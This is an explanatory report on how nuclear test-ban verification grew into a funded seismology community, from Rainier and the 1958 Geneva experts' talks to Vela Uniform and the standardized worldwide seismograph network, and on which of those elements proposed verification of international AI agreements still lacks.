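# How verification science communities were built and what AI verification lacks

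## What is verification, and what does a verification community consist of?

Verification means gathering and weighing evidence to judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control has the longest history of verification. Governments have verified limits on nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons, in some cases for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether governments could also verify agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). Two states that distrust each other might agree, for example, to test powerful AI systems for certain dangers before releasing them, and each would want proof that the other had done so. AI verification means checking claims or commitments about how someone trains, runs or secures AI systems.

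A verification community consists of the researchers, engineers, inspectors, funders and institutions that make such checking possible for one kind of agreement. A community for verifying nuclear test bans developed in earthquake science over about four decades, with a great deal of government money. AI verification has only the start of one. The size of this gap, and how fast anyone could close it, depend first on what verifiers do.

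### Monitoring, verification and the judgement of compliance

A United Nations expert panel (2007) defined verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. That definition covers two jobs, which different people usually do. Monitoring is the collection of measurements and records, such as a seismograph trace, a satellite photograph or an inspector's count of missiles. Verification uses this information to judge compliance. Ifft makes the same distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution* and adds that in popular usage "verification" often covers both.

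Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, divides verification into five components. Treaty language defines what is forbidden and therefore what to look for. Monitoring systems collect data. Analysts then sort the data, compare sources and piece together what the other side is doing, though some details always remain unclear. Evaluation is the judgment of whether those activities comply with the treaty. If they do not, the final component is resolution, in which a government may raise its concern privately, ask for an explanation or press the other side to correct the problem.

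Evaluation, in Woolf's words, is "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty wording may not settle the case, the data will leave doubts that no analyst can resolve, and someone has to decide whether an ambiguous activity is worth disputing. The wording can also determine whether clear evidence shows a violation at all. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans any nuclear explosion (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026) but not preparations for one. A clear satellite image of preparations at a test site would therefore not prove a violation, and according to Ifft it would not even justify a request for an inspection.

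Inspectors tend not to judge whether a state has broken a treaty. Ifft explains that under treaties between two states, an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes inspections less confrontational and allows for evidence that the team never saw. The United Nations panel likewise left final responsibility for assessing compliance with the states themselves, even where an international body does the checking.

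Verification does not require perfect detection. The panel gave it three aims: to detect violations, to deter them and to build confidence. Woolf writes that American officials have in the past called a treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A treaty can still be useful if small breaches with no military significance go undetected. Much of the argument over any treaty is about which breaches are militarily significant.

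### Missed detections and false alarms

Every monitoring system has a detection threshold, the smallest event or violation it can reliably detect. For underground nuclear tests, seismologists state the threshold as a magnitude or as a yield, the energy of the explosion in kilotons of TNT equivalent. Wind, ocean waves and road traffic constantly shake the ground, and this noise masks the signals from explosions below the threshold.

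After detecting an event, analysts must determine whether it was forbidden or innocent, such as whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Seismologists call this discrimination, and it requires a clearer signal than detection does. Analysts can make two kinds of error: a missed detection, in which they overlook a violation or mistake it for something innocent, and a false alarm, in which they mistake something innocent for a violation.

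Reducing false alarms tends to increase the chance of missing a real test, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 1,000 earthquakes a year of about the same strength as a small nuclear test, and also sets off one secret test. Analysts score each event by how much it resembles an explosion and treat everything above a cut-off as suspect. At a lenient cut-off, they flag 90 percent of explosions and 1 percent of earthquakes. They will probably catch the test, but they will also flag about ten earthquakes, so any one alarm has about a one-in-twelve chance of being real (0.9 divided by 10.9). A stricter cut-off that flags just 0.1 percent of earthquakes reduces false alarms to about one a year, but if it also flags only 60 percent of explosions, the chance of missing the test rises from 10 percent to 40 percent.

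Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the analysts need more stations, stations closer to the event, and more events of known origin with which to refine the score. They are also more likely to catch a country that has to test more than once. If the country needs three tests, the chance that the strict cut-off misses all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. That calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and a country that has found a reliable way to muffle explosions would have a better chance of escaping detection.

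Both errors have political costs. During the Cold War, Ifft recalls, some people were too willing to see nuclear explosions in earthquakes, and the resulting furor sometimes pushed governments to make statements about compliance before analysts had finished. The process went better in October 2024, when the CTBT's monitoring stations picked up two small seismic events in northern Iran. Research on distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was key to confirming that both were natural, according to a monitoring official whose conference talk appears in the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years of Nuclear* (2025).

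### Three test-ban treaties

The test-ban treaties came in three steps, and each step gave the verifiers a harder measurement to make.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but contained no verification provisions. The United States watched for violations with its own equipment, which could detect the flash and radioactive debris from an explosion in the open air. Underground tests, which were harder to detect, stayed legal. The dispute over how to detect them had already led the US government to start Vela Uniform, its research programme on the subject.

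In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Verifiers now had to determine the size of an explosion as well as detect it. A companion treaty of 1976 covered explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Both governments pledged to respect the limits, but ratification stalled. The US Senate did not consent to the two treaties until 25 September 1990, after negotiators had completed extensive verification protocols, as van der Vink and Paine recount.

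The CTBT, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Seismologists therefore had to study small seismic events, which include many earthquakes and mining blasts. The CTBTO, the Vienna-based organisation preparing for the treaty to enter into force, already runs the monitoring network. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 187 signatories, but the treaty is still not in force because all 44 states listed in its second annex must ratify it first.

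### The parts of a verification community

A working verification community needs a sponsor with a lasting reason to pay, instruments, ground truth, trained people, shared procedures, and a forum whose findings rivals accept. These six parts are the criteria for assessing both the older fields and AI verification in the rest of this report.

The sponsor has to be patient, because the work takes decades and, if all goes well, finds no violations. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) warns that large swings in funding drive away talent, raise costs and delay technology. In the United States, one office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, spends more than $500 million a year on research and development in this area. The State Department's arms control bureau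 had about $11 million for it in 2020. Treaties are only part of the reason for such spending. Woolf points out that the United States and Russia would run their satellites and listening posts even without an agreement to verify, because the same systems supply basic intelligence. Even a rich sponsor can be half-hearted. When Congress asked the nuclear agency for a plan on monitoring and verification, the agency sent two pages, then four when Congress asked again. Congressional auditors found that both versions lacked the detail Congress had requested.

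Instruments are the most visible part of a verification community, and the work of building and maintaining them never ends. The CTBT's network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries to detect waves in the ground, sea and air and to sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, the CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations. During 2025, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support.

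Ground truth means cases whose real nature is known independently, so that analysts can calibrate a method and find out how often it errs. Earthquakes are plentiful, but researchers have to set off the explosions themselves. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to American allegations that China tests in secret by decoupling, which means setting off a device in an underground cavity that muffles the shock. The experimenters know the size, place and time of their blast and can compare their instruments' readings with those facts, although a chemical explosion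 only approximates a nuclear one.

Much of what trained people know is not written down. The Seismological Society of America reports that Sergio Barrientos, director of Chile's seismological centre, told the 2025 conference that the possible loss of key staff, and the know-how they had built up over long careers, kept him awake at night. Inspectors also cannot carry out a real CTBT inspection until the treaty is in force, so they can only rehearse. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries did so in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). It was the first full field exercise since 2014, a gap long enough for much of a team to move on.

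Shared procedures let an analyst in one country rely on a reading from another. The CTBTO certifies a station only if it meets common technical specifications, and reviews the certificate after any equipment change that significantly affects the station's performance. Calibrating the seismometer is not enough, because the digitiser, the data link and the ground at the site also affect the measurement, as the retired seismologist Horst Rademacher pointed out at the same conference.

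The last component is the forum, where evidence becomes a finding that others will believe. Few states can analyse raw seismic data for themselves, and Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia could reach an informed view of technical activities alleged in Iran. The CTBTO's data centre in Vienna helps by supplying its members with both data and analysis. Ifft also concludes from Iraq, where the weapons that the United States had alleged before the 2003 invasion were never found, that most of the world will believe a respected international body more readily than any single country. The 1963 treaty has managed without such a body because each government needed only to satisfy itself. A forum matters when one state has to convince others. Even then, governments hold back intelligence, so an international body can sometimes establish that a state is breaking the rules but should be wary of certifying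 that it is not.

### What verifiers of an AI agreement would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a possible rule, under which developers must test a powerful model for how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Verifiers would have to establish that the declared computing was what its owner said it was, with the model trained as described and the test results genuine. They would also have to establish that there was no undeclared computing, by accounting for the use of every known AI data centre and ruling out hidden ones. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, a limit roughly comparable to the yield threshold in a test ban. It also distinguishes the technical rule from its purpose, since a model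 whose developer stayed under a cap on computing operations could still be unsafe. A test ban is simpler in this respect because the explosion is itself what the parties want to prevent.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the state that must show its compliance the prover and the state that checks it the verifier. In most agreements each side would be both. Verifying AI agreements depends more on the prover's cooperation than seismic verification did. Waves from an underground explosion cross borders whether or not the state responsible consents, but states have no reliable way to learn from outside what another state's chips are computing. Satellites can show the buildings that house the chips and the power supply, but little else.

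Checks between states also differ from audits of companies under domestic law, although the two may use some of the same tests. A third-party auditor, which some US proposals call an independent verification organization, is an outside body that checks an AI company's practices. A legislature can back such an auditor with fines, courts and the power to demand documents, but no comparable authority stands over two rival states. The prover may have an intelligence service to help it hide things, and it may suspect the verifier of using inspections to steal models or military secrets. Domestic audits could still train people and try out methods that an international agreement would later need, but China and the United States would each have little reason to accept a certificate from an auditor that answers to the other's government.

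## How did the test-ban talks turn seismology into a funded science?

Before 1958, only a few tens of institutions around the world practised seismology, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, and pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support. Jesuit colleges had operated stations since 1900, alongside networks that national agencies and universities ran more or less independently. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a field that depended mainly on "a handful of dedicated workers".

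Seismologists' equipment was adequate for studying earthquakes but poor for comparing measurements between stations. They locate an event from the times at which its waves reach different stations, but stations had no reliable timekeeping until crystal clocks became readily available after the Second World War. At the end of the war, most observatories also lacked properly calibrated instruments, so the same ground motion could look larger at one station than at another. Stations recorded on paper, and the records rarely left the institution that owned them. All the records came from earthquakes or small chemical explosions, so seismologists had no known examples of the nuclear explosions they would need to detect under a test ban.

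### Rainier

The United States first moved a nuclear test deep underground because of fallout. In 1956 American testers sometimes waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. On 19 September 1957 they set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test beneath the Nevada Test Site. It was the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed underground. They announced it in advance so that seismic stations could try to record it, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event* recounts.

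Rainier made a test ban harder to verify, because a contained explosion releases no debris for aircraft to collect. Distant observers could detect one only by its seismic waves, and people soon disagreed about how far Rainier's had travelled. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, announced that stations had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (400 km) away. If that was the limit, almost no station outside the Soviet Union would have detected a similar Soviet test. Scientists who knew the data protested, and the AEC raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska.

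The AEC's first figure was badly wrong, but its second showed only that the signal had reached Alaska. Richards and Zavales found that the Alaskan trace contained numerous wiggles about as large as Rainier's over 24 hours. Analysts who did not already know when the explosion had happened would have had little reason to pick out that one. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of comparable size, so analysts first have to work out which wiggles at which stations belong to the same event, a step seismologists now call association.

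Rainier was also the only data point for the first official American study of whether underground tests could be detected. Early in 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who became the best-known opponent of a ban, objected that the panel had not considered deliberate cheating.

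### The Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but in May 1958 he agreed to a meeting of experts. The Soviet government regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat with its scientists. The American government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible and sent three junior State Department observers. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the three American delegates were a critic of the ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman.

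The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with four Western and four Eastern countries taking part. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. Underground tests were harder, and the size of the monitoring network came to depend on them.

The experts accepted only one criterion for telling explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moves when the P-wave arrives. (The P-wave is the fastest seismic wave, a pulse of compression much like sound.) An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. This method needs a clear signal at several well-placed stations. It also needs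 stations that no one has tampered with, because, as Western experts pointed out, anyone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

Each delegation proposed a network suited to the explosions it wanted to detect. The Soviet side suggested 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect explosions in the air, and thought existing earthquake stations were sufficient for underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet delegation called unacceptable. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, supplemented by ten ships. This network would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Estimates of how many events would remain unexplained and need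 inspection each year ranged from 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American).

The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but left open whether a country could veto an inspection. Nobody built the network. In *The GSE Story*, a talk on the history of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, Console (2025) estimates that the network would have allowed monitoring down to about magnitude 3 rather than 4. The experts had therefore designed a better system than they realised, but they could not have known this with data from only one nuclear explosion.

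### New explosions, new estimates

The agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958, just before a testing moratorium began, the United States ran the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground shots. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, produced seismic data good enough for judging the Geneva system. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the system would reach 90 percent identification only at about 20 kilotons, not 5. Explosions made smaller waves than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes looked like a test of any given size. Background noise also hid the direction of first motion more often than they had expected.

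Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, then gave Congress much higher numbers. He estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear the true figure for those two countries was about zero. Romney had put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year, but the modern count is about 7,500. He had also overestimated the smallest magnitude at which a network could work and underestimated the magnitude of an explosion of a given yield. All three errors inflated his estimate and made a manageable problem look hopeless.

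Soviet negotiators refused for months to consider the new data. Scientists from both sides met to discuss it in November and December 1959 and disagreed about almost everything. The Soviet experts said that the American seismograph, designed by the Caltech instrument specialist Hugo Benioff, did not match the one specified in Geneva. They also wanted to discard readings from roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km away. Those distances are about where a "shadow zone" lies, in which the structure of the upper mantle bends waves away from the surface and makes the source look weaker than it is. Discarding those readings raised Blanca's average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1.

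Small choices of this kind had large political effects. The American scientists fitted the relation between magnitude *M* and yield *Y* (in kilotons) as *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviet scientists as *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. A one-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit decrease in magnitude, so this gap of 0.55 multiplies the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for the explosion by about 3.5. The American team counted 25,000 earthquakes a year above the one-kiloton level. The Soviet team first counted 7,400, close to the ratio the two formulas predict, and later cut its figure to 3,000.

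Later measurements supported neither line. A formula published in 1981 gives magnitude 3.92 for one kiloton in Nevada, halfway between the two. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the figure is 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had argued. The comparison is rough, since the delegations also disputed which magnitude scale to use, but it shows both had missed that the same explosion makes a stronger signal in some kinds of rock than in others. They could not have worked out the size of that difference from two good shots in Nevada.

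Every scientist at the 1959 talks sided with his own government. But Barth found no evidence in the verbatim records that the Soviet experts disbelieved their own arguments, or that American officials had told the American experts to disagree. The data were so sparse that honest people could interpret them either way, and the obvious remedy was to collect more.

### Hiding a test in a large cavity

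More data of the same kind would not have answered the other American objection, that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a cavity. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the Air Force, worked out the theory of this technique, called decoupling, in 1958 at Teller's suggestion. An ordinary buried bomb crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure at the wall stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, so the wave is much weaker. Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test.

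A White House advisory panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner examined the idea in March 1959. Berkner sent the panel's analysis to Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The panel compared the theory with Rainier, where rock 110 metres from the explosion had moved 15 centimetres. It found that the signal could theoretically be reduced by a factor of about 700 at the low frequencies that distant stations record. A network that could detect a five-kiloton explosion might then miss a 3.5-megaton one. Nearby stations recording higher frequencies would lower the factor to about 350 for a one-kiloton signal.

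Decoupling was a serious possibility for tests of a few kilotons, but the size of the cavity required made it impractical for the largest. In rock that could withstand 50 atmospheres, the tester would need about 150,000 cubic metres for each kiloton, or a sphere 33 metres in radius. The panel considered washing a cavity of a million cubic metres out of a salt dome, which would take six months to a year, cost $4 million to $7 million, and hide about seven kilotons. Because the volume needed is proportional to the yield, hiding 3.5 megatons would require a spherical cavity about a kilometre across.

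The panel's formal conclusion, more cautious than the theory, was that a tester could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". In Hardtack II, one shot had produced a signal ten times weaker than another of about the same yield, without anyone trying to muffle it. But the panel did not know how rock behaved under such pressures or how often it cracked, and cracks would let the cavity expand and strengthen the signal. The theory also predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than explosions in the open air actually produced, which the panel called a paradox. The panel recommended experiments with chemical explosives, leading up to full-scale nuclear shots.

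The Soviet side at first reacted to the theory with outrage, asking why a nation serious about a treaty should spend money on ways around it. When Latter and Bethe formally presented it at the talks in late 1959, the Russians "seemed stunned", Bethe later recalled. One Soviet scientist argued that a large cavity would have essentially no effect, and another that it might make the signal stronger. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side later admitted that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Barth writes that they dismissed it as speculation. The argument for the theory is hard to attribute to American politics alone, since Latter opposed a test ban and Bethe was one of its most prominent supporters. Small British experiments with TNT seemed to support the theory. So did Project Cowboy, an American series of chemical explosions in cavities in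 1960, though the signal was reduced by a factor of less than 300.

### The Berkner panel's advice

In January 1959, Killian originally asked Berkner's group whether existing technology could improve the Geneva system without adding manned posts inside the Soviet Union. The group's seismologists included Benioff, Romney, Frank Press and Jack Oliver.

The group, officially the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), picked out four promising techniques. One was to use the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, in addition to the P-wave. Earthquakes and explosions produce these surface waves in different proportions, and the panel estimated conservatively that they would identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Another was to lower seismometers several thousand feet down boreholes, away from surface noise, which might make small signals ten times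 easier to detect.

A third proposal was to put 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Adding their signals strengthens a wave that reaches all of them and partly cancels the noise, which differs from one instrument to the next. If the noise at each instrument were independent, ten times as many instruments would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Neighbouring instruments pick up some of the same noise, so the panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5.

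The panel's most powerful but least practical proposal was to fill the gaps between posts in earthquake regions with unmanned stations 170 km apart, about 35 for each manned post. Richards and Zavales report that this network could have identified 98 percent of one-kiloton events. The equipment would have cost $10,000 to $30,000 a station, not counting roads or helicopter pads, and someone would have had to visit every station each month or two. The panel also warned of "occasional spoofing", since the stations would stand unguarded in the country they monitored.

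In the long run, the panel's more important view was that seismology had received less support than many other sciences, and that vigorous research would bring improvements nobody could yet predict. It urged the government to re-equip the world's existing stations within a year, acting alone if necessary. It later outlined annual budgets of about $18 million, plus $12 million in each of two years for chemical and nuclear explosions. The seismologists on the panel were recommending some 25 times the existing support for their own field. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the Geneva talks had also shown how little anyone knew.

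### From a report to Vela Uniform

The Defense Department acted on the advice within six months. On 2 September 1959 it began a research programme on detecting foreign nuclear explosions, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), and gave the money to its new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The programme, called Vela, covered explosions underground, in the atmosphere and in space. Researchers on the underground part, Vela Uniform, were to lower the detection threshold, find reliable ways to tell explosions from earthquakes, and develop techniques for inspecting suspicious sites.

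ARPA had a small staff and worked through other agencies, each of which received an order and a sum of money and then hired universities and companies. In its own list of orders, ARPA dates the general Vela order to the Air Force to 18 September 1959 and the first for Vela Uniform to 2 October. By about the spring of 1963 the largest Vela Uniform orders were these:

| Agency | Work ordered | Amount |
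|---|---|---|
| Air Force Technical Applications Center | Vela Uniform in general | $47.9 million |
| Air Force Office of Aerospace Research | Research programme | $25.2 million |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Project Dribble, explosions in a salt dome | $15.8 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | Vela Uniform in general | $9.4 million |
| Coast and Geodetic Survey | Vela Uniform in general | $7.6 million |
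| Geological Survey | Paths and travel times of seismic waves | $5.0 million |

Three military agencies held about three-quarters of this money, but much of the research took place elsewhere. At a petroleum geologists' meeting, Charles Bates, who worked on the programme, invited unsolicited proposals from American and foreign companies and non-profit bodies. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) already lists universities, private organisations and four federal departments and agencies as participants. ARPA's smaller orders paid for a study of the Earth's crust in South Africa, seismic work in the Arctic Ocean and an international seminar on how salt deforms.

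Bates puts the programme's budget at $10 million for the first fiscal year, which ended in June 1960. Eisenhower announced a major expansion in May 1960, and by January 1961 the programme was spending at a rate of about $66 million a year. Bates called the programme the largest scientific effort then under way in the United States on anything terrestrial.

Spending on seismology cannot have stayed at $66 million a year. The National Research Council puts the total before 1970 at $202 million, uncorrected for inflation, and three years at that rate would almost have used it up. The higher rate probably reflects the programme of experimental explosions, including nuclear ones that the government then postponed because it could not agree with Moscow on safeguards. Over the decade, the total averages about $20 million a year, close to the $18 million that Berkner's panel had outlined. It paid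 for large groups of seismometers and a worldwide network of standard stations as well as research.

The funding continued after the negotiations that had prompted it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, and Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director that year, later recalled that Vela Uniform had been "at that time irrelevant" to the treaty, though it became important afterwards. The United States wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing underground with or without a ban, so the programme had a sponsor even if the talks failed.

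### What the money did to the discipline

Barth calculates that the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and turned a small academic discipline into "a major academic-industrial-military endeavor". Companies and military agencies took a share of the money, but the National Research Council estimates that universities still received around $6 million a year from ARPA up to 1983, more than eight times what all of pure seismology had received nationally before 1960.

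The new money widened what seismologists studied. To judge whether a faint wave came from an explosion, they had to know how the rock along its path had changed it, so the programme paid for basic research on the structure of the Earth. *Vela Uniform as of Early 1963* (Bates and Pakiser, 1963) reported better knowledge of the crust and upper mantle and of how seismic noise varies with depth, and described work on the ocean floor. Records from the standard stations later gave earth scientists important evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates.

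Some of the same people worked on both. Oliver, the Berkner panel member, was a seismologist at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory and later took part in the plate tectonics research. In *Oral history interview with Jack E. Oliver* (Oliver, 1998), Barth asked about that work and about how Vela Uniform had changed seismology. A day later Barth interviewed Bryan Isacks, a younger Lamont seismologist who had also contributed to plate tectonics. *Oral history interview with Bryan L. Isacks* (Isacks, 1998) covers the programme's influence on Isacks's career and on the field. The two careers show how closely the military programme and the basic science had become linked, although two successful scientists from one well-funded observatory are not a fair sample of the profession.

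This dependence on the military had dangers. Berkner's reports went to the White House marked "Confidential" and "Secret". Defense officials planned to add weapons-effects studies to nuclear explosions that they presented as seismic research, and the Soviet government protested that these explosions could help develop weapons. In March 1961 American negotiators offered to seek legislation that would let Soviet scientists look inside the devices.

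However, much of the work was open from the start. Romney published the disputed Hardtack data in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* in 1959, and Congress reprinted RAND's paper on decoupling a year later. Most of the standard stations were outside the United States and recorded earthquakes as well as explosions. Openness mattered for verification too, because scientists in other countries could check American claims only if they could see the evidence.

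The sponsor still influenced which questions seismologists asked, even though the results were published. Between 1963 and the negotiations for a comprehensive ban, the United States generally had to monitor Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union, typically more than 2,000 km away. Seismologists therefore intensively studied the waves that arrive at those distances, especially to estimate yields. They paid less attention to the stronger waves within about 1,000 km of an explosion until the 1990s, when a treaty with monitoring stations inside each country became a real prospect. Richards and Zavales write that seismologists then had to return to these waves.

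## How were the seismographs, shared records and test explosions put in place?

A seismograph responds strongly to some frequencies and weakly to others, so instruments of different designs draw different traces of the same wave. Seismologists who only wanted to know when a wave arrived could tolerate these differences. Test-ban monitors needed instruments that all responded in the same, known way, because they relied on the height of the trace to estimate the size of an event and to compare its fast waves with its slow ones.

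Vela Uniform paid for the seismographs and shared records through the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN). It also built large groups of linked seismometers to pick up weaker signals and set off explosions of known size to test seismic methods.

### One design for every station

The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency with years of experience running earthquake observatories, installed and managed the network with Defense Department money. A National Research Council committee guided the design. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, the committee wanted reliable, proven instruments that didn't need extensive further development.

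Columbia University's Lamont observatory developed the first successful long-period seismographs, which record slow vibrations, in the early 1950s with Defense Department funds. Lamont tested long-period instruments at widely separated stations in 1956 and 1957. A small firm in Pasadena began manufacturing a version in 1958, according to *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014). The network could be built quickly in the 1960s partly because the instrument that was hardest to develop was already ten years old.

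Each station had six seismometers. Three recorded fast vibrations, with periods of around a second, and three recorded slow ones, with periods of roughly 15 seconds or more. In each set, one instrument measured vertical motion and two measured horizontal motion at right angles to each other. The designers left a gap between the two ranges of periods because the ground trembles constantly at periods of about three to nine seconds, mostly from ocean waves, and this noise would have obscured other signals.

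An operator at a noisy site could turn down the magnification without noticeably changing how the instrument responded to different frequencies. The short-period magnification ran from 3,125 to 400,000, in seven doublings. The equipment sent a known pulse through the system at the start and end of every record. The shape of the recorded pulse showed how the instrument was responding that day, so a seismologist anywhere could convert the trace back into ground motion and compare it with a trace from another continent. No earlier network had made such comparisons widely possible. A crystal clock accurate to one part in ten million (about a second in four months) controlled the timing and was checked against radio time signals every 12 hours.

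### Installation and open records

In May 1961 the US Commerce Department announced that technicians would re-equip 125 existing stations in 65 countries and islands. They would start in August and finish late in 1962, according to the press release reprinted in *The new U. S. Coast and Geodetic Survey Seismological Laboratory at Albuquerque* (1961). Berkner's panel had wanted the job done within a year. The first station opened in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in October 1961, and there were 89 by the end of 1963, according to the Charles Darwin Foundation, which hosted one of them in the Galápagos. The Coast and Geodetic Survey had installed 111 by 1965 but did not finish until 1971, with Brasília, according to the US Geological Survey fact sheet *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory* (2011).

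The Galápagos station took more than a year to complete. Builders worked on its housing from March to December 1963, and the seismograph and a second generator to power it were installed the following April and May. The USGS's *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971) reports 115 stations in 61 countries and territories, including ones in a castle in Italy, a police station in Iceland and an abandoned gold mine in Australia. Jon Peterson trained the installers in Albuquerque and directed their work, according to the summary of *Oral history interview with Jon Peterson* (Barth, 1997).

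Most stations went to institutions already interested in seismology, often universities that could not have afforded the equipment. In return, local staff changed the photographic paper on six drums every day, developed it and sent it to the United States. A data centre then photographed each sheet on 70-millimetre film, according to the USGS's *Preserving Historic Earthquake Records and Photos of the Instruments that Recorded Them*. At six sheets a day, 115 stations would produce about 250,000 sheets a year. *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN film chip preservation project* reports that the centre made about 3.7 million of these film copies for the years 1962 to 1978. It must therefore have received most of what the stations recorded.

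The 1961 announcement promised that the records would be open to "competent researchers of all nationalities". This was an unusual offer for a military programme, and more generous than the terms on which the test-ban treaty's own network later shared its data. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) reports concern among those running the treaty's network that its data should be used only for test monitoring. Attitudes changed after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, but outside researchers still had to submit a proposal for each dataset they wanted.

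The WWSSN was also cheap. By 1967 Vela Uniform had contributed about $9 million, other American institutions more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps more than $6.5 million. The total was about $150,000 a station, and partners outside Vela paid slightly more than half. Estimates of Vela's total spending by 1970 differ widely, from $202 million by the National Research Council to $450 million in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by the Norwegian seismologists Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. Vela's contribution to the network was less than 5 percent of either figure.

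*The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019) notes that the seismograph stations covered most of the non-communist world. They therefore left out the territory the United States most wanted to monitor.

### How an array finds a weak signal

Better instruments at single stations could not recover a signal weaker than the local noise. Ringdal and colleagues write that a network of single stations was not enough to detect and identify underground tests. Seismologists therefore turned to arrays, groups of seismometers spread over an area and connected to a central computer.

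A wave from a distant event reaches the seismometers in a predictable order. The P-wave, which arrives first, comes up steeply from below, so its front sweeps across the surface at 12 kilometres a second or more. At 12 kilometres a second, it reaches a seismometer 120 kilometres further along its path ten seconds later. The computer shifts that seismometer's trace back by ten seconds, shifts every other trace by its own delay, and adds them all together, a method seismologists call beamforming.

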